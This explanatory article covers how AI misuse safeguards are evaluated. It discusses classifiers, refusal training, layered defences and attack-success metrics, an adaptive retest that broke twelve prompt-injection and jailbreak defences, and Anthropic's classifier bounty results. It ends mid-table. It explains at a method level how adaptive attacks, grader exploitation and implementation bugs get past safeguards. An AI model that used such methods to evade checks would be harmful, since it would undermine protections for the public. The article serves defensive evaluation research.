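# How well AI safeguards hold against determined attackers, and how this is measured

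## What AI safeguards are and what it means for them to hold

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use of an AI system. Most safeguards discussed publicly apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large bodies of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Much of what they learn can be used for both good and harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that training data on pathogens lets a model support vaccine research but might also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Removing such knowledge would damage the model's legitimate uses, so developers rely more on controls over who may use a finished model, what it will answer and what happens to people who misuse it.

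The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. It also finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses.

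### The path of one request

Suppose someone wants help with a dangerous biological procedure from a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers and that users reach over the internet. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards are fairly typical.

Access rules apply before a person types anything. The developer may require proof of identity, which makes it harder to open a new account after a ban. It may also restrict some versions of a model to a smaller group of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, of which Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

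The request then goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate automated system that checks requests, answers or a model's internal signals and blocks what it flags as harmful. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, it checks every request, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. A developer can also choose a softer response than rejection. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passed flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

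If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. Developers train refusal by giving the model examples of declined requests and by rewarding answers that human or AI graders prefer. This training changes the model's behavior but, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, not its underlying capabilities. An attacker may therefore still be able to extract an answer that the model was trained to refuse.

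An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together. It can catch exchanges where the question looked harmless but the answer doesn't. Some versions run while the model is still writing and cut it off.

Other safeguards act later. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes automated systems that look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Staff can review what these systems flag. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer temporarily suspend a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warn them, then ban their account, and in the worst cases report them to the police. The developer would also pay people who report bypasses and update its models every 24 hours to block those bypasses.

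Defence in depth means using several safeguards together, so that one can catch what another misses. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify, lose much of this protection. The developer has no user accounts to ban, and whoever runs the model decides whether to attach a classifier.

### Bypasses, and two ways to test for them

A bypass occurs when someone gets something from a system that its safeguards should have prevented. A jailbreak is a bypass that the system's own user achieves through how they present a request. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a field. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", and the thresholds can be strict. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count only a method that anyone can apply mechanically to a question and that yields the same response as unrestricted access would.

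In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system acts against its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" injection and also uses the term prompt injection for "direct" injection, in which users try to override the developer's instructions. The narrower sense, which covers only indirect injection, is more useful for judging safeguards because it distinguishes the attacker from the user.

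A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes approach until something works. OpenAI used both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. The static test used prompts that other AI models had written to beat earlier GPT models. In the adaptive test, automated attackers reacted to Astra's answers over several turns.

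Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether an old weakness has returned. But they can overstate how well a new model's safeguards hold if its developer has trained it on similar attacks. OpenAI tried to control for this by taking half of the static prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training.

### What a claim of effectiveness must specify

The claim that safeguards work can be tested only if it specifies what they should prevent and which attackers they should withstand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to start by stating the requirement their safeguards should meet, and recommends that they also state the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they are making. In practice, this means specifying the attacker's skill, time, money and access, and the outcome the attacker wants.

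Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Safeguards that hold against this novice might fail within an afternoon against a professional. Access can matter as much as skill, since an attacker with many accounts or a high limit on requests can try more attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, to get a conservative estimate. Results also become outdated as new jailbreaks appear, so the AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment.

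The claim must also say which part of the system was tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, which are one layer of protection among several. Classifiers and monitoring also protect the full product, so the result does not imply that 8.5% of such attacks would succeed against it. The percentage also does not measure how long a skilled person would need to find a request that works.

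### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The share of requests a model refuses is the simplest metric to measure but also the easiest to inflate, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score despite being useless. When a model does answer, the attacker still gains nothing if the answer is wrong, vague or freely available elsewhere.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and it means little unless a study states what it counts as an attack. One study may count each attempt, while another counts each harmful request and treats it as a success if any attempt worked. Researchers often use an AI grader to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that many such graders count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack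 can also fool the grader along with the model. If a developer uses the same grader as a filter, the defence gets a perfect score because the filter blocks every answer the grader would count as a success. Rando and colleagues add that companies update their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

Effort is the time, money and skill that a bypass takes. To measure it, Clymer and colleagues propose red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours spent to harmful requests fulfilled. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Constant bans would interrupt the testers, so they keep their accounts and take a time penalty whenever they would have been banned. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying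 to get around the identity checks.

Harm prevented is what the public cares about, and it depends on facts that no test of a model can supply. One of these is uplift: how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools available to them. Clymer and colleagues write the expected yearly harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates R without the AI system and again with the protected system. The difference is the harm that the system adds.

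In this model, safeguards work only by delaying the attacker. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and gains nothing from more. If an unprotected model supplies ten a day, the attacker has all 100 after ten days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker has them after 40, and the safeguards stop only the people who give up between day 10 and day 40. If few people do, the safeguards prevent little harm, even if the measured effort to get around them is impressive.

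The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and says it is hard to apply where a handful of requests is enough to cause serious harm. Much of the model also rests on expert judgement. The model still illustrates how the consequences of a bypass can come much later. In one simulation with example parameters, risk crossed the danger threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared.

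### Illustration: repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts is therefore weak against anyone who can easily make 100 of them.

Even with much better figures, the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of queries in an automated test of indirect prompt injection. By the same formula, the remaining 0.21% gives an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and an 88% chance in 1,000. Some developers now report results over a series of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects figures for prompt injection within ten attempts, and in OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak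 test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker's budget allows.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the error can run in either direction. Suppose that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average is still 1%, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. An adaptive attacker, on the other hand, learns from each failure, so p rises along the way, and a universal jailbreak brings it close to 1 for everything that follows. (Uncertainty of a related kind affects testers, since a run of failed attacks does not prove that p is zero.)

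Bans limit n, the number of tries an attacker can make. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the developer closes an account after ten failures, each account gives the attacker about a 10% chance, and 100 tries take ten accounts. If each account takes two days to obtain, an attack that might have lasted minutes now lasts almost three weeks. Bans cause this delay only if the developer notices the failed tries.

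### Illustration: layers

Three layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the common picture of stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up.

Engineers have long known that separate layers of protection share weaknesses more often than one would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

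For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. With both miss rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the pair misses 4.6% of attacks instead of 1%.

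Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured something close to this on 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Combining different kinds of mechanism seems to help more than adding another of the same kind. Improving one layer may also do nothing for the whole stack. When Yang extended the rules, their own misses fell by 20%, but the additions caught no harmful action that any combination of three judges had let through.

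No attacker in Yang's experiment adapted to the safeguards, and one who did could look for attacks that both layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models against attackers who knew the defence. Multiplying the separately measured rates understated how much got through the combined safeguards in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also understated the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked, giving 60% when the measured rate was 83%. Testing layers separately helps a developer find the weak one, but measuring how much they stop together requires attacking the complete system.

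### Illustration: rare misuse

A classifier might catch 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others. If 100 out of 10 million requests were harmful, it would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would identify real misuse.

A developer that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people. Human reviewers would be better at telling real threats from false alarms, but at five minutes per flag the work would take around 840 hours. A second classifier with the same error rates would cut the list to 98 true alarms and ten false ones, again assuming that errors are independent. That assumption may not hold, because a vaccine researcher's question could easily trigger both classifiers.

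Adjusting a classifier to flag fewer requests makes it miss more harmful ones. When the potential harm is very large, developers tend to accept the false positives, and some deliberately block a margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warned users that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and that it expected more disruption at launch than it intended in the long run.

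The 99% in this example also applies only if the 100 harmful requests resemble the ones the developer used to test the classifier. They probably don't if they all come from one person who is looking for a way past the classifier.

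## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and several smaller organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which used adaptive attacks to retest twelve defences for language models. The paper reports attack success rates above 90% for most of the twelve, while the developers of most of these defences had originally reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

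The team tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through tools such as email and calendars, carries out office tasks. Some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

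### The defences and their first results

Three of the defences change the text the model receives. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers developed, marks outside material so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model further on example attacks so it learns to resist them. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are classifiers.

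Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a separate model a small secret task along with the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails the task. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions, the outside material probably caused them, so MELON raises an alarm.

The developers' own results looked strong. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that Spotlighting cut the share of successful attacks from more than 50% to below 2%. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that 0.32% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o with a version that also added defensive text to the prompt. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reported that 1.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, against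 14.7% for the same model without the extra training. Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks in its developers' tests, which included some simple adaptive attacks.

### What the retest found

The values below come from the paper's summary chart, which the software developer Simon Willison transcribed in *Prompt injection* (2025). In most rows, the adaptive figure is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked. In the AgentDojo tests, a search program had up to 800 attempts at each case. Data Sentinel's figure measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's.

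| Defence | Method | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% |
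| Model Armor | Classifier | 0% or 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Several figures in the column for fixed or weak attacks come from the retesters' own runs of AgentDojo's built-in attacks on newer models, rather than from the developers' claims. This is why Spotlighting starts at 28%. For Model Armor, the paper gives 0% in its chart but 28% in its detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

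PIGuard, Data Sentinel and MELON kept the attack success rate below 90%. The rate also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search program succeeded in 47% of cases against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

Part of the rise in each row comes from giving the attacker more tries. Even with no defence, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 30% under the fixed attack to 100% under the search program. Comparing the protected and unprotected model under the same attack is therefore more informative. On that comparison, Spotlighting lowered the success rate by one percentage point and PIGuard by 29. However, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

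The before-and-after comparison is also unfair to Spotlighting in one respect. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks text with special delimiters, but Hines and colleagues' figure of below 2% comes from two stronger versions, which they recommended instead. They had found that delimiters only halved the attack success rate on one model, and warned that an attacker who knew about the delimiters could easily get around them.

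The comparison is cleaner for Meta-SecAlign because both teams used the same model and benchmark, although the retest covered only 80 of AgentDojo's cases. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues accept that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

A separate retest also found that defences weaken under adaptive attacks, though the attacks succeeded less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven of the twelve defences on a small open-weight model. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks on these three succeeded up to 50% of the time. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers with an attack that manipulates the model's internal representation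 of the text.

### Why the first tests misled

Many developers had tested against a fixed set of attacks. Hines and colleagues used 1,000 documents, all containing variations on one simple attack that made success easy to verify. Zhu and colleagues used four known attacks. Developers often build their defences using attacks similar to those in the test, so a defence can learn to recognise those attacks and little else.

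Other developers ran automated searches for new attacks, but usually with general-purpose programs and small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used three types of search. The first uses the model's internal calculations to guide the search, which they found unreliable for language models. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding successful attacks, and the third keeps the most promising attempts and varies them.

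A test that allows only a few attempts can hide a weakness completely. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model's scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training it found a few examples that partly worked, then improved quickly. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defence was secure. But most of the AgentDojo searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so many of these defences would have failed a fairly modest test if the attacker had been able to learn from the responses.

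The early tests also tended to ignore how each defence worked, which matters particularly when a defence relies on a secret. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3, the search program got past MELON in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% when given the published paper and code.

An attacking program can exploit the scoring system. During the StruQ tests, one learned to get high scores with output that revealed nothing about the defence, so the retesters checked successful attacks by hand.

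### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded, but did not know which defences, if any, were in place. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

The human and automated tests overlapped on 29 scenarios. Human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search program succeeded in 69%. The most efficient participants needed only 50 queries, while the program was allowed up to 800. But hundreds of people tried, and the program ran only once on each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest therefore shows that a crowd finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but it gives much less support to the idea that a typical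 human attacker is better than a program.

### The same cycle in image recognition

In 2013 and 2014, researchers showed that small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Others published defences, and attackers repeatedly broke them with variants of simple, known methods. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Carlini is one of the retest's main authors, and Wagner co-authored Meta-SecAlign.

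Training image models on a fixed set of altered images failed, much as training language models on a fixed set of attacks later did. Researchers obtained meaningful protection only by generating new attacks against the model throughout training, and that protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. Rando and colleagues note that even the narrow problem of tiny pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

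Programs that needed little computing power could find strong attacks on image defences better than people could, so anyone could run a demanding test. Language is harder to search automatically, and Nasr and colleagues consider the adaptive testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. Developers often run an attack program from earlier work without adjusting it to their defence.

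### The standard the retesters propose

Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard from computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows how a system works. Their recommendations to developers and testers come to the following:

- Design the attack for the particular defence, give it substantial computing power and keep improving it.
- Use human attackers as well. Developers should spend time trying to break their own defence, and companies should tell their testers which defences are in place.
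- Check the decisions of automated graders.
- Release the code and make the defence easy for outsiders to query.

They regard surviving an automated attack as necessary but insufficient, and warn developers against treating the attacks in their paper as a target.

Practice has changed unevenly since then. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new training defence against prompt injection, still limits its claims to fixed attacks. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking program never received a signal it could use to improve, so they rightly declined to count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

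### What follows for deployed products

Most of the twelve were research defences, but Model Armor is a Google product, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Gemini's developers tried a variant of Spotlighting. The retest mostly examined one defence at a time, and nobody banned attackers who failed suspiciously often. In the automated tests of classifiers, the attacker also received the classifier's confidence score, which a commercial service could withhold. A 90% success rate in these conditions therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of getting past a complete product, such as one with the layered classifiers that Anthropic tested with thousands of hours of attacks.

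However, the retest did include some combinations of defences. When Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard in front of Meta-SecAlign, the search program succeeded in 64% of cases, about the same as the 61% with PIGuard in front of the ordinary version of the model.

Attack success rates for one commercial model are lower but rise with repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker's success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

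The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads outside material. Planted text can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They add that these systems suit a limited range of tasks.

Some defences that restrict an agent's actions or output from outside the model have since done better. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against fixed rules. It cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and say that a stronger attack might do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied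 on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is far easier to recognise than harmful advice, so this result probably does not extend to jailbreaks.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, more than doubled the attack success rate against a defence called DRIFT, but to no more than 9%. Many of the defences that stopped fixed attacks also made the agent considerably less useful.

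### The case for raising an attacker's cost

A breakable defence may still be worth having if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. Nasr and colleagues' results give some evidence of how hard each defence was to break, though the study was not designed to measure this. The search program needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence. Spotlighting raised the median to 14 and PIGuard raised it to 46. With MELON, the median was 13 queries on Llama 3.3 and 77 on the Meta-SecAlign version of the same model, and the success rate fell from 95% to 84%. These medians exclude cases in which the program never succeeded.

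An attacker who can leave a program running overnight can make 77 queries almost as easily as 13. If the developer closed each account after ten failed attempts, the same attacker would need eight accounts instead of two. With prompt injection, the developer might not notice the failures, because attackers can practise on their own agents and look much like customers testing a product.

The contest gives less consistent evidence. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was used. Each comparison covers a single task, and the prizes for short attacks encouraged people to resubmit attacks that already worked, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes.

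Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers limited but useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem in a statement that Willison quotes. In the same statement, Stuckey described overlapping guardrails and a system for quickly identifying and blocking attack campaigns. Willison welcomed the rapid response, because a company that can monitor all its users can shorten the life of a new attack. He was more sceptical of the guardrails, arguing that a motivated attacker will find whatever gap remains. He favours Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which would stop an unsupervised agent from combining untrusted material, access to sensitive data or systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally.

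How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who needs the same trick to work on thousands of people loses most of the profit if the developer blocks it within a day, but someone who wants a single confidential file needs the trick to work only once.

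## Anthropic's classifiers after thousands of hours of attack

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Constitutional Classifiers, which block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had already paid outsiders to attack earlier versions of the classifiers, and it still does. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested published defences as they stood, whereas Anthropic has repaired and retested this one several times, so its record also shows how a defence changes under attack.

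Several systems share the name. The first bounty programme, which paid people to report jailbreaks, tested a prototype. The public tested another research version in February 2025. Neither is the production system that protects Anthropic's customers, so a result for one system may not hold for another.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the example rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allow explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

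A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category in the rules. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. Harmless requests collected from contractors help the classifiers learn what to let through. If the threat changes, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

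The original design combines an input classifier with an output classifier that runs while the model writes. After each token, which is a word or part of one, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Because a single estimate above a set threshold ends the answer, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier on a mixture of its current estimate and its highest estimate so far:

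p = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max σ(z_τ), for τ ≤ t

Here zₜ is the raw score after token t, σ converts a score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Starting with the current estimate makes early training more stable.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic announced the programme in summer 2024 and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

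Testers had to find a single method that would make the protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer passed if an AI grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in a typical answer from an unprotected model. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers passed. They knew how the system was designed, and most could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

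No report counted as a universal jailbreak, which required passing answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 85 valid reports had passing answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report had more than five passing answers. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic publicly gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours". The researchers based their estimate on usage logs, calibrated with the hours that 69 testers reported, and they warn that it may be too high.

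One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let the system output up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. It is reasonable to exclude this report when judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have benefited from the error.

Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading scheme. Their answers contained details that earned points, but Sharma and colleagues judged these answers much less useful for causing harm than an unprotected model's. This makes the partial successes less alarming. It also means that testers spent some of those thousands of hours on beating the grader, so the total overstates how hard they attacked the classifiers.

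In a separate analysis of a random tenth of the testers' queries, about 16% produced a harmful answer without safeguards. The figure was 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The prototype was too strict to deploy because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built classifiers from a smaller model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, these raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to computing costs. In a static test with 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

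The announcement presents the two sets of results together, but the bounty testers spent their hours attacking the prototype, and the low refusal rate comes from a different version that they never attacked. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the bounty's wider set of rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get past classifiers protecting a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

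Nobody finished in the first five days, but four entrants passed every level in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because it needed considerable adjustment for some questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic counts as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

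According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Even someone who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. On seven of the eight questions, passing answers scored lower on average than an unprotected model's, probably in part because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

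The 339 participants averaged about 11 hours each, a third of the time the fastest successful entrant needed. Active testers in the first programme averaged about 26 hours. If the prototype they tested was at least as hard to break as the demonstration system, many of them probably stopped too early to have had much chance.

The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have updated them or investigated people who kept triggering them.

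### From demonstration to product

Anthropic designed the production system of May 2025 to use smaller classifiers than the demonstration and produce fewer false positives, and warned that these changes might make it less robust. That month, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty of up to $25,000 on a pre-release version, then moved the testers to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). This and other red teaming had revealed several working jailbreaks by the time Anthropic published the safeguards report, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

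Anthropic's plan relied on fixing reported jailbreaks quickly. A language model generates variations on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. In a trial, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of the attacks from the first bounty. This cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless material, with false positives rising from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions.

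Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for the system would still be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

Government testers also found several universal jailbreaks against versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose wider record the next section covers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they reported, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards' architecture. These testers had more access than bounty hunters get, including internal documentation, unprotected models and the classifiers' scores.

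### What the 2026 version changed

The original output classifier read answers without the requests that produced them, and attackers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

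To save money, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. False positives in the first stage matter less because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe that uses the model's own internal signals. While a language model writes, it computes a large set of numbers for every token. The probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of these numbers, scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. During training, its scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not raise an alarm. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the work. For a medium-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with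 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier therefore caught more attacks, much as Yang found that different kinds of safeguard complement each other. But the test was static, and when Anthropic published earlier work on such probes in 2025, it cautioned that they needed adaptive red teaming before anyone took the results at face value.

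### Red teaming the 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four systems, including the older design. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions, and an answer again counted only if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak was "high-risk" if it got answers to at least six questions and universal if it got answers to all eight. The maximum reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 during the tests.

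| System | Model protected | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
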